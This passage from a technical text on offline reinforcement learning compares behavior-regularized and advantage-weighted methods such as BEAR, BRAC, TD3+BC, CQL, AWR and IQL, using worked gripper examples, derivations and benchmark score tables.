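The strongest method on these tasks at the time was BEAR (Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction), published by Kumar and colleagues in 2019. They argued for a support constraint instead of a density constraint. If an operator goes lower first only 10% of the time, the data still include what happens afterward, so the learned policy should be free to go lower first every time.

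BEAR measures departure with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This compares two sets of actions through a kernel K, which is 1 for identical actions and falls toward 0 as they get farther apart:

MMD² = E[K(x,x′)] − 2E[K(x,y)] + E[K(y,y′)],

where x and x′ come from the learned policy and y and y′ from the behavior policy. If the kernel between closing at once and going lower is 0.5, a policy that always goes lower has an MMD² of 0.81 from the 90/10 operator. Had the operator never gone lower, it would be 1.00. The KL divergence is 2.30 nats in one case and infinite in the other, so in this example the exact MMD separates a rare action from an absent one less sharply than KL does. Kumar and colleagues' case for MMD concerned the version that BEAR estimates from samples.

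In BRAC's terms, BEAR uses a policy penalty with MMD as the divergence. It has four critics and mixes their lowest and highest estimates with the same weights as BCQ. It adjusts α during training, raising it when the average MMD exceeds a threshold and lowering it when the MMD falls below that threshold.

When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended threshold, α kept rising throughout training. The policy almost never met the constraint, so BEAR was in effect using an ordinary penalty with a large weight.

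### What made a difference in BRAC

Wu and colleagues used four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. They trained an agent online on each until its return reached 1,000, or 4,000 for HalfCheetah, and then recorded five datasets of a million transitions for each robot. One dataset contains only the agent's own actions. In the other four, 40% of the transitions come from the agent alone, 40% from the agent with added noise and 20% from random play. These four differ in the noise used in the noisy portion. Two replace 10% or 30% of the agent's actions with random ones, and two add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3 to every action.

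For each variant and robot, they tried six learning rates for the actor and five constraint strengths, and kept the pair with the best average return over the five datasets. They measured these returns in the simulator, so the scores are biased upward, as in the EMaQ comparison. At test time, they also drew ten actions from the learned policy at each step and executed the one with the highest critic value. As the last section showed, this can move behavior up to 1.40 nats from the policy that the penalty shaped.

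This table averages the returns over the five datasets.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained agent | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| Cloning | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| MMD, policy penalty | 2,412 | 6,168 | 1,902 | 2,857 |
| MMD, value penalty | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
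| KL, policy penalty | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| KL, value penalty | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |

The value penalty beats the policy penalty in all eight pairs, by 2% to 17%. Most of BEAR's refinements did not help:

- A fixed α did consistently, though modestly, better than BEAR's adjustable one.
- Two critics were clearly safer than one, which sometimes failed to learn a good policy on Walker2d. Four were only marginally better than two.
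- Taking the lower of two critic estimates was slightly better than the weighted mixture, except on Hopper.

The choice of divergence mattered little. The researchers compared MMD and KL with two alternatives that need no clone of the behavior policy. Both train an extra network to tell the policy's actions from the recorded ones. One uses the network's output to estimate the KL divergence, and the other uses it to estimate the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that one set of actions must move to match the other. None of the four was consistently best, but the two with the extra network were more sensitive to their settings.

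That result counts against BEAR's argument, since KL and Wasserstein penalties compare whole distributions and did about as well as MMD. Wu and colleagues also briefly tried two divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. They suspected that this was because of their data. In these robots, noise mostly leads to different states instead of several different actions in the same state, so matching support is nearly the same as matching probabilities. They expected the two to differ in problems with fewer states.

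The broadest finding in the BRAC paper was that comparisons between penalties depend on tuning. In early experiments, the researchers applied the learning rate and penalty strength that suited MMD to KL, and wrongly concluded that KL was worse. They also found that the critic's average value was not a good guide for choosing settings without a simulator, even when the estimates looked reasonable.

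### One extra term

If the details matter so little, a very simple penalty might be enough. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) starts from TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), a standard online algorithm. TD3 improves on DDPG mainly by training two critics and using the lower estimate in the target. DDPG is the method that failed on fixed data in the BCQ experiments.

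TD3's actor outputs one action per state, so its KL divergence from a continuous behavior policy is infinite. The penalty has to measure the distance between actions instead, and the natural choice is the squared error that cloning minimizes:

Q(s, π(s)) − α(π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. Dividing by α does not change which action is best. Writing λ for 1/α gives the objective of TD3+BC:

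λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

TD3+BC changes only TD3's actor update, which takes one line of code. A larger λ, the weight on the Q-value term, weakens the constraint to the data. The next section describes methods that keep behavior cloning as the whole objective but give better actions more weight.

The difficulty is that Q has no fixed scale. Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1, so its squared error is at most 4, but the size of Q depends on the rewards. If someone changed the reward for landing the can from 1 to 100, Q would grow a hundredfold and the penalty would lose nearly all its influence. Fujimoto and Gu therefore divide by the average size of Q in each batch of transitions:

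λ = 2.5 / (average of |Q(s,a)|).

Fujimoto and Gu chose α = 2.5 for TD3+BC from five candidates, using one random seed on two Hopper datasets, and then used it everywhere. Values of 2 and 3 worked equally well, while 1 and 4 hurt performance on some datasets. The rule adjusts for scale but does not find the right penalty strength for each dataset, a problem that a later section covers. They also rescaled each state variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helped somewhat.

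### How far the policy moves

The squared penalty makes it possible to calculate how far the critic can pull the policy. Suppose that near the recorded action the critic's estimate is a straight line with slope g, so that moving by d changes it by gd. The actor then maximizes

λgd − d².

Setting the derivative λg − 2d to zero gives d = λg/2. If the action has several components, each one moves by λ/2 times its own slope.

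Suppose the average Q in the can task is 0.5, so that λ = 5, and the critic's estimate rises by g = 0.04 per unit of sideways movement. The policy then moves 5 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.10 from the recorded action, which is 5% of the full range from −1 to 1. Making the rewards a hundred times larger would make g a hundred times larger and λ a hundred times smaller, so the policy would still move 0.10.

The policy moves in proportion to the critic's slope, so an error in the slope changes the movement by the same factor. If extrapolation error makes the slope ten times too steep, the policy moves 1.0, half the full range. Real policies will not follow the formula exactly, because it holds only while the critic is roughly linear over that distance and because a single network has to fit all states at once.

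Unlike the TD3+BC formula, a KL penalty depends on how much the recorded actions vary. If the policy and the clone are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by d adds a penalty of αd²/(2σ²), and the best shift is gσ²/α. With the same slope g and α = 0.05, the policy moves 0.128 where the operator's actions vary widely (σ = 0.4), but only 0.002 where they are nearly identical (σ = 0.05). TD3+BC moves 0.10 in both places, although a shift of that size may be harmless in open space and ruin a grasp.

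Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) made a related criticism in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*. They argued that a penalty with the same weight in every state does not guarantee any improvement on the behavior policy and can be too strict where the learner has good reason to be confident. Their method varies the weight by state, lowering it in states that the learned policy visits often relative to the data.

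### Scores, speed and unreliable results

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL in 2021. They compared it with CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) and Fisher-BRC, a successor to BRAC that trains a generative model of the data and builds it into the critic. The table gives normalized scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Dataset | Cloning | CQL | Fisher-BRC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
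| Random | 4.2 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 26.0 | 46.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Medium-replay | 20.9 | 28.8 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| Medium-expert | 56.4 | 68.9 | 96.8 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 107.9 |

TD3+BC scored a total of 979 across the fifteen datasets, about the same as the more elaborate Fisher-BRC's 975. It did worst on random data, where the recorded actions it stays close to are bad. The CQL scores come from a rerun of its published code, which gave lower results than the CQL paper reported.

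The comparison also included a version of BRAC with a policy penalty, using scores from earlier papers. Its total was 284, less than half of cloning's 595, and it scored 3.8 on the HalfCheetah expert data, where cloning scored 105.2. Wu and colleagues had tuned BRAC for each robot and used no expert data, so their success did not carry over to a different benchmark.

Scores also depend on the version of the data. When Fujimoto and Gu reran TD3+BC on a revised version of D4RL, its score fell from 99.5 to 59.3 on Hopper's medium data and rose from 25.2 to 81.8 on Walker2d's medium-replay data.

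On the same hardware, a million training steps took 39 minutes for TD3+BC, 2 hours 12 minutes for Fisher-BRC and 4 hours 11 minutes for CQL. The penalty added less than five seconds to TD3+BC's time.

Fujimoto and Gu also ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. An agent trained online with TD3 showed little difference, but policies trained offline, including those from TD3+BC, often did much worse in their worst episode than on average. Performance also swung from one evaluation to the next near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped.

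An offline learner is supposed to be tested only once, after training, so a bad final version goes straight into use, whereas an online learner can keep training or go back to an earlier version. TD3+BC's policy always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy cannot explain the swings in its performance. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the policies reached unfamiliar states and acted badly there, as behavior-cloned policies do.

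### Separate strengths for actor and critic

TD3+BC became a standard baseline that newer methods regularly claimed to beat, but many of them also used larger networks and other small improvements. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added those improvements to TD3+BC to see how much of the reported gains came from them.

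Their method, ReBRAC, also restores the value penalty and gives it its own strength. The actor maximizes Q(s,π(s)) − β₁(π(s) − a)², with Q rescaled as in TD3+BC, and the critic's target becomes

r + γ[Q(s′,π(s′)) − β₂(π(s′) − a′)²],

where a′ is now the action the dataset records at the next state. BRAC used one α for both. Since a value penalty adds up over future steps, the best value for the critic need not be the best for the actor, and two numbers let a researcher set them separately.

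The other changes are:

- three hidden layers in each network instead of two
- larger training batches for the locomotion tasks
- *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals between layers of the critic
- a discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99 in the ant mazes, where a reward 500 steps away is worth 0.61 instead of 0.007

Tarasov and colleagues then removed one change at a time. Their average normalized scores on D4RL were:

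| | Locomotion | Ant mazes | Simulated hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| One strength for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |

Using separate strengths for the actor and critic penalties adds less than one point on average, and so does the critic penalty itself. This fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that a value penalty helps only slightly. The actor penalty and layer normalization are both essential. Other researchers had found that layer normalization prevents extreme extrapolation by the critic. In the ant mazes, restoring the old discount factor cut the score from 75.3 to 21.0.

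No single change was enough. Adding larger batches to plain TD3+BC, for example, reduced its overall score to 7.9. ReBRAC's advantage therefore comes from a combination of changes, most of which are unrelated to how the method measures distance from the data.

### CQL: lowering the critic's estimates

CQL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the actor's objective free of any behavior penalty and changes the critic. Besides fitting the Bellman target, the critic minimizes an extra term, which in its common form is

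α[ln Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded a)].

The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smooth maximum over all actions. Reducing this term lowers the values of actions the critic rates highly and raises those of recorded actions. The Bellman target counteracts these changes for actions in the data but not for actions that never appear, so the estimates for those unseen actions fall until the actor no longer favors them. With continuous actions, the program approximates the sum by sampling.

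In the gripper example, the critic values closing immediately at 0.30 and going lower at 0.40. The gradient of CQL's smooth maximum pushes these values down in proportion to exp Q, with weights of about 0.475 on closing and 0.525 on going lower. The data term pushes them up in proportion to how often each action appears in the data, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The net push is 0.425α upward on closing and 0.425α downward on going lower, whether or not the 0.40 is accurate. CQL therefore also favors the operator's habits, but it does so by changing the values that the actor follows.

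CQL is an example of *pessimism*, the practice of lowering an action's value estimate when data about it are scarce. BRAC's value penalty also lowers estimates, but only based on how far the learned policy diverges from the behavior policy at later states, whereas CQL adjusts each action's value directly.

In practice, CQL relied on more than this term. Its published code first trained the actor by imitation for 40,000 steps, used a larger network and a lower learning rate for the actor, and chose the best of ten sampled actions during evaluation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed such adjustments, CQL's performance dropped sharply on many datasets.

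CQL still did better on Walker2d data made up equally of random and expert transitions, scoring 100.3 to TD3+BC's 28.8. On the same mixture for HalfCheetah, however, TD3+BC scored 101.9 and CQL 73.3. Fujimoto and Gu suggested that TD3+BC did poorly on Walker2d because plain cloning is weak on that robot's expert data and a cloning penalty would inherit that weakness.

### When demonstrators do two different things

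A more basic flaw of squared error is that the penalty can be lowest for an action that no one took. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer the gripper around the left side of the can, at −0.5 on the sideways component, and half around the right side, at +0.5. The average squared error of an action π is π² + 0.25, which is smallest at 0, where the gripper goes straight ahead and knocks the can over.

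The critic may not correct this. Suppose it values the left approach at 0.50 and the right at 0.54, and its estimates in between lie on a straight line because the data contain no actions there. The slope is 0.04, so with λ = 5 the policy settles at 0.10, still heading into the can. Reaching the right-hand approach would take λ = 25, which would also loosen the constraint fivefold in every other state.

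A KL penalty has the same problem if the clone of the behavior policy is a single Gaussian. The flow models described in the last section avoid it, but a flow policy must still be trained to choose high-value actions.

Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *Q-Flow* with toy datasets in which each action is a point on a spiral and the reward rises along the curve. A good policy would concentrate on the high-reward part without leaving the spiral. They test two existing methods, FBRAC and flow Q-learning (FQL).

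FBRAC uses the flow as the actor and sends the critic's gradient back through every step that turns noise into an action. With a strong cloning term, it reproduced the spiral accurately. Weakening that term to give the values more effect made training unstable.

FQL's one-step policy turns a noise vector ε into an action and stays near a flow that only clones the data. It maximizes

Q(s, π(s,ε)) − α‖π(s,ε) − flow(s,ε)‖².

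Both networks receive the same ε, so if the flow turns some ε into the left-hand approach, the penalty measures distance from that approach, not from the average of left and right. The displacement formula then applies to each approach separately. With α = 0.2 (equivalent to λ = 5) and the same slope of 0.04, the left approach moves to −0.40 and the right to +0.60, and both still go around the can.

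A distance penalty discourages switching sides. Moving from the left approach to the right one gains 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 in the scaled objective but adds 1.0 in squared distance, so the policy keeps the worse approach for half of its noise vectors. In the spiral experiment, FQL trained stably but could not capture the shape of the data, which Doo and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of a one-step policy.

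### Anchoring a policy to a flow

FQL must still run the flow for several steps, typically ten, to produce each reference action during training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, avoid this with *flow anchoring*. Their policy turns ε into an action π in one step. The program picks a random point on the straight line between ε and π, evaluates the flow's velocity v there once, and penalizes

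‖(π − ε) − v‖².

The penalty is small if the flow would carry that point in the same direction and at the same speed as the policy did. If the policy chose an action between the two approaches to the can, the flow's velocity near the end of the line would usually point strongly toward one side, so the penalty would be large.

Lee and colleagues prove that the squared Wasserstein distance between the policy and the cloned flow is at most e^(2L) times the average penalty, where L limits how sharply the velocity can change from point to point. This bound can be loose, since the factor is about 55 at L = 2. Their method, FAN, applies the penalty to both the actor and the critic's target, as ReBRAC does. Its critic learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average.

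Q-Flow keeps the many-step flow as its actor but avoids sending gradients back through it. Between noise and finished action lies a series of half-formed actions, x_τ, where τ runs from 0 to 1. Because the flow is deterministic, each half-formed action leads to exactly one finished action. Doo and colleagues train an extra network V to predict the critic's value of that finished action. They then train the flow toward the velocity

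(a − x₀) + (1/λ)∇V,

where x₀ is the noise, a is the recorded action and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. The first term is ordinary cloning with a flow. In this formula a larger λ means a stronger constraint.

The extra term can shift actions from the left side of the can to the right, which a distance penalty discourages. Some half-formed actions near the middle will finish on the left, with a value of 0.50, and others on the right, with a value of 0.54. V rises from left to right across the boundary between them, so its gradient pushes half-formed actions near the boundary to the right. More of them then finish on the right, and the policy never has to execute an action in between.

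The original critic could not supply this gradient reliably because it was trained only on finished actions. When Doo and colleagues used it on unfinished actions, it helped in some tasks but failed on a humanoid maze and on ant soccer. V also has a weakness, because it has to track a flow that keeps changing during training.

The table gives success rates, in percent, on OGBench tasks. The FAN column comes from Lee and colleagues, and the other columns come from Doo and colleagues.

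| Task | ReBRAC | FQL | FAN | Q-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 81 | 79 | – | 89 |
| Ant, giant maze | 26 | 9 | – | 40 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 22 | 58 | – | 83 |
| Ant soccer | 0 | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Arm, 3×3 puzzle | 21 | 30 | 100 | 49 |
| Arm, 4×4 puzzle | 14 | 17 | 42 | 29 |
| Arm with two cubes | 12 | 29 | 46 | 36 |

Both papers took many baseline scores from earlier work, and the scores do not always agree. Lee and colleagues report 16% for ReBRAC at ant soccer, not 0%, so small differences in the table mean little.

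FAN's result on the 3×3 puzzle is probably due in large part to its critic, because Value Flows, which also learns the distribution of returns, reached 87% there. With the critic held fixed, flow anchoring was compared with penalties modeled on ReBRAC and FQL, and it was the best or within 5% of the best on four of five tasks. FAN also trained 5 to 14 times faster than the other methods with distributional critics. On D4RL's simulated-hand tasks, however, it scored 53, while the older ReBRAC scored 59.

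Q-Flow averaged 54.4% over fifty tasks, compared with 43.8% for FQL and 31.0% for ReBRAC. Doo and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger training for every method, including more critics, extra pessimism and, on some tasks, policies that choose several actions at once. Q-Flow averaged 47.5% on this harder set, against 44.8% for the best competitor. It scored 38% with two cubes, where that competitor reached 65%, and it never solved the 4×4 puzzle with sparse rewards. ReBRAC, which still uses squared error and a policy with one action per state, had the highest score in the giant ant maze, 54% against Q-Flow's 41%.

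## Advantage-weighted regression: copying the better actions more closely

TD3+BC adds a cloning term to an objective that otherwise follows the critic's gradient. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses only a cloning objective, but weights the recorded actions differently. If the operator fumbled one grasp and made a clean one from almost the same position, AWR trains the policy on both but gives the clean grasp more weight.

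### Where the weights come from

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from an identity for how much a policy π improves on the behavior policy:

J(π) − J(π_β) = E[Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here J is a policy's expected return, A is the advantage under the behavior policy, and π chooses the actions. Each advantage is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s). When these terms are discounted and summed along a path, the V terms cancel in pairs, leaving the return minus the value of the starting state.

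The sum runs over the states that π would visit, and an offline learner cannot observe those. Peng and colleagues use the dataset's states instead. The approximation is good only while π stays near the behavior policy, so they cap the average KL divergence between the two. A Lagrange multiplier turns the cap into a price β on each nat of divergence (this β has nothing to do with the subscript in π_β). In each state the policy then maximizes

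Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) − β KL(π, π_β),

with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

A(s,a) − β[log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s)] − constant = 0,

and therefore

π*(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action with probability 0 under the behavior policy keeps probability 0, however large its estimated advantage.

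This is also the exact solution to the first section's KL-penalized objective with α = β, because Q and A differ only by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state. That section compared three policies for the gripper above the can. The best of all possible policies under this objective goes lower first 23% of the time at α = 0.1, 45% at α = 0.05 and almost always at α = 0.01.

The price has to suit the size of the rewards. Suppose landing the can pays 10 instead of 1. The operator's advantages become −0.1 for closing at once and 0.9 for going lower first, and the formula gives:

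| | Close at once | Go lower first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 0.90 | 2.46 |
| New probability at β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Weight at β = 0.2 | 0.61 | 90 |
| New probability at β = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

### Regression on recorded actions

The formula describes an ideal policy, and a network still has to learn it. Peng and colleagues minimize KL(π*, π), which amounts to giving high log-probability to actions drawn from π*. Nobody can draw from π* directly. But π* is just the behavior policy with extra weights, and the dataset is already a sample from the behavior policy. So the network maximizes

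E[exp(A(s,a)/β) · log π(a|s)]

over the recorded pairs (s,a).

Every action in this expression comes from the dataset. A critic never scores actions proposed by the actor, so training can't push the actor toward an unseen action that the critic overrates. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(π, π*), would average over the learned policy's own actions, and each would need a score and an estimate of its probability under the behavior policy. The original form of AWR estimates a recorded action's advantage without a critic that scores actions, by subtracting V(s) from the return that followed the action. A second network learns V(s) by regression on the recorded returns.

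The objective leaves out Z(s). In the table, the gripper state has Z = 1.06 at β = 1 and Z = 9.55 at β = 0.2, while a state whose actions are all equally good has Z = 1. At β = 0.2 the gripper state therefore gets almost ten times as much total weight. A network that could fit every state separately would learn the same policy with or without Z(s). A network with limited capacity will fit the states with large differences in advantage more closely than the rest.

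The exponential weights also grow very fast. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 in all their experiments. At that value, an advantage of 0.9 gives a weight of e¹⁸, about 66 million. A single such transition would dominate a training batch, so they clip every weight at 20. Any advantage above 0.15 then gets the same weight, so among those actions, training no longer favors the excellent over the good. Clipping also holds the policy closer to the data. At β = 0.2, it would cut the probability of going lower first from 0.94 to 0.79.

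### What AWR achieved online and on fixed data

Peng and colleagues first tested AWR as an online algorithm. In each round the agent collected about 2,000 steps and then trained on the latest 50,000, so the behavior policy was a mixture of the agent's own recent policies. The table gives average final returns over five runs. Reward-weighted regression (RWR), which Peters and Schaal published in 2007, weights actions by exp(return/β) without subtracting V(s). PPO and SAC were leading online algorithms of the time.

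| Robot | RWR | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |

AWR matched SAC on three of the five robots, though it needed more experience, and did much worse than SAC on the humanoid. In a separate test, simulated characters imitated recorded human and animal motion. On a humanoid's spin kick, AWR scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for PPO and 0.05 for RWR.

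Removing V(s) from the weights noticeably hurt performance, even though subtracting V(s) multiplies all the weights in a state by the same factor and so cannot change the ideal policy there. The factor differs between states, so it changes how much each state influences a network with limited capacity. Without the subtraction, at β = 1, a state with typical returns of 9 would outweigh one with typical returns of 1 by a factor of about 3,000, regardless of how good the actions were.

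For the offline test, Peng and colleagues recorded a million steps per task from policies trained with SAC, then ran AWR unchanged on that data. They published the results as a chart, without scores. AWR matched or beat the policies that produced the data and did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, which are more complicated. PPO did poorly, and plain cloning often beat TD3 and SAC.

### AWAC: the same weights with a bootstrapped critic

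Methods that rely on whole returns, including AWR, learn slowly. On HalfCheetah, they needed about ten times as much experience as actor-critic methods. *AWAC* (advantage weighted actor critic; Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) kept AWR's policy update but computed the advantage from a critic trained with the usual actor-critic target.

Nair and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could train on old data and then continue training on the robot. They found that methods like BEAR, which need a model of the behavior policy, struggled because this model fit worse as new experience arrived. BEAR then improved very slowly, and when they loosened its constraint, its performance dropped at the start of online training. Weighted regression needs no such model because it trains the policy on actions taken directly from the stored data.

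For a simulated five-fingered hand, the training data combined 25 human demonstrations with 500 attempts by a policy cloned from them. AWAC learned to rotate a pen within 120,000 further steps, equivalent to 20 minutes of real time. Other actor-critic and offline methods made little progress on two harder tasks, opening a door and moving a ball, in the time allowed. AWAC also worked on three physical robots: a claw turning a valve, an arm opening a drawer and a hand repositioning an object. After offline training, it performed about as well as the best alternative, then improved steadily while the others improved slowly or not at all.

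AWAC's policy step still uses only recorded actions, but its critic's target scores the learned policy's own next action, so extrapolation error can return.

### When each state has only one recorded action

Even with an accurate critic, AWR can reduce to plain behavior cloning. Suppose a state appears only once in the dataset, with one action of weight w. The policy that maximizes w · log π(a|s) gives that action probability 1, whether w is 90 or 0.6. In *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) prove that when every state in the data has a single recorded action, AWR's ideal update is behavior cloning. Robot data almost always meets this condition because continuous states practically never recur (see the section on BCQ).

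In practice AWR can still favor good actions, because a network tends to give similar answers in similar states and so must compromise between the actions taken in them. Kozakowski and colleagues doubted that this was reliable, since deep networks can separate very similar inputs. They tested it with a game in which the player flips one of N bits at each of five steps, gaining 1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 for the reverse, so the best possible total is 5. AWR began to deteriorate at N = 8, which allows only 1,280 states, and at N between 20 and 30 it struggled to gain even 1 point.

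The proposed remedy, Q-value weighted regression (QWR), draws several actions per state from the policy that collected the data, scores each with a critic and weights them all. QWR still played the game well at N = 30. After 100,000 steps of online learning on HalfCheetah, the median return was 2,323 for QWR, −0.4 for AWR and 5,492 for SAC. In offline learning from 50 trajectories per task, QWR matched or exceeded AWR.

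In exchange, the offline version loses some of AWR's safety. The dataset doesn't show what else the behavior policy might have done, so Kozakowski and colleagues assumed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 around each recorded action. That spread is wide for actions scaled from −1 to 1, so the critic has to score many actions that aren't in the dataset.

### Why one step of improvement can be enough

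On fixed data, AWR's advantages describe the behavior policy throughout training, so the method evaluates that policy and improves on it only once. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) studies this one-step approach. The critic learns from the target r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action recorded at s′ in the dataset, so it never has to evaluate an unseen action during training. This way of training the critic comes from SARSA, an old online method.

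With exact advantages, one step to the ideal policy π* cannot lower the return below the behavior policy's. The behavior policy scores 0 on the penalized objective, and π* scores at least as high. In every state, the average advantage of π* is therefore at least β times its KL divergence, which is never negative, and the result follows from the identity above. For the gripper at β = 0.2, the average advantage is 0.84.

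Further steps would help if the critic could evaluate each new policy accurately, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that it cannot. Estimates for a policy that did not collect the data have high variance, and each round of optimization exploits errors from the previous one. Their one-step method beat the published results of iterative methods on a large part of D4RL and was less sensitive to its hyperparameters. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Brandfonbrener and colleagues got their best results with exponential advantage weights. They suspected that favorable structure in the environments and behavior policies also helped.

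The limitation appears when the benefit of one choice depends on a later choice that the operator usually got wrong. Suppose that after approaching the can from the left, the operator made a grasp worth 0.9 one time in ten and otherwise failed, while after approaching from the right every grasp was worth 0.3. The operator's average value is 0.09 on the left and 0.30 on the right, so a one-step method favors the right. But the same method would also learn the good grasp, which makes the left approach worth 0.9. Discovering this requires a second round of evaluation. A later section covers a theorem that compares one step with several.

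### Implicit Q-learning

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), Kostrikov, Nair and Levine designed implicit Q-learning (IQL) to allow several rounds of improvement without scoring unseen actions. Like SARSA, IQL uses only recorded actions, but it replaces the average over those actions with something close to a maximum, using a statistic called an *expectile*.

The τ-expectile of a random quantity x is the number m that minimizes the average of

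|τ − 1(x < m)| · (x − m)²,

where 1(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. Values above m get weight τ and values below it get weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and a higher τ pulls it upward.

Take the gripper with its original values, 0.30 for closing (90% of the data) and 0.40 for going lower (10%). The expectile balances the two pulls:

τ × 0.1 × (0.40 − m) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × (m − 0.30).

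The solution is 0.31 at τ = 0.5, 0.321 at τ = 0.7, 0.35 at τ = 0.9 and 0.392 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, the solution approaches the value of the best action that the behavior policy could have taken. In the first section's terms, this builds a support constraint into the critic. They tune τ because values near 1 make the optimization harder.

IQL alternates between training two networks. It moves V(s) toward the τ-expectile of Q(s,a) over recorded actions, and moves Q(s,a) toward r + γV(s′) with squared error. Q therefore averages over the outcomes of each action, and V takes the expectile over actions only. A single network would take the expectile over outcomes too, which would overrate actions that sometimes succeed by luck. If a sloppy grip holds the can one time in five, for example, the expectile would give that one success too much weight.

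If a state has only one recorded action, the expectile is that action's estimated value, so IQL, like AWR, relies on the network to generalize across similar states.

Once it has a critic, IQL extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression, clipping the weights at 100. The policy does not affect the critic. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for the ant mazes, with temperatures equivalent to β = 0.33 and 0.1 in AWR.

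This table averages the methods' normalized D4RL scores over nine locomotion datasets, all six ant mazes and the two largest mazes.

| Method | Locomotion | Ant mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Cloning the best 10% of trajectories | 74.0 | 22.4 | 3.0 |
| AWAC | 50.1 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| One-step, exponential weights | 76.1 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
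| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 | 15.4 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 | 43.6 |

On locomotion, one step of policy improvement does as well as many, and cloning only the better trajectories comes close. These datasets include many near-optimal trajectories, so a method gains little by combining parts of different ones. The large-maze datasets contain few or none, and the one-step method scores zero on them. AWAC does well with online training, but when trained only offline it does no better than cloning on locomotion. ReBRAC later did better on the mazes with the same kind of penalty as TD3+BC, so TD3+BC's low maze score doesn't show that the penalty is at fault.

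Another million steps of online practice also raised IQL's total over the six mazes from 370 to 474 out of 600, while CQL's rose from 152 to 231 and AWAC's stayed at 108.

IQL's results depend on implementation details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed one design choice at a time and found that a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%. Training the policy after the critic instead of alongside it reduced the return by 16.3%, even though the policy doesn't affect the critic in either case.

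### Is the critic really the weak point?

Most of the methods so far try to make the critic more reliable. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether the step from critic to policy might be limiting performance instead. They studied only methods that train the critic before the policy, so that they could compare different ways of training a policy from the same critic.

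They trained critics in three ways: SARSA, IQL and a contrastive method (CRL) for tasks with a specified goal. To each critic they attached three kinds of policy step:

- AWR
- following the critic's gradient with a cloning term, as TD3+BC does (they call this DDPG+BC)
- sampling N actions from a clone and executing the one with the highest score

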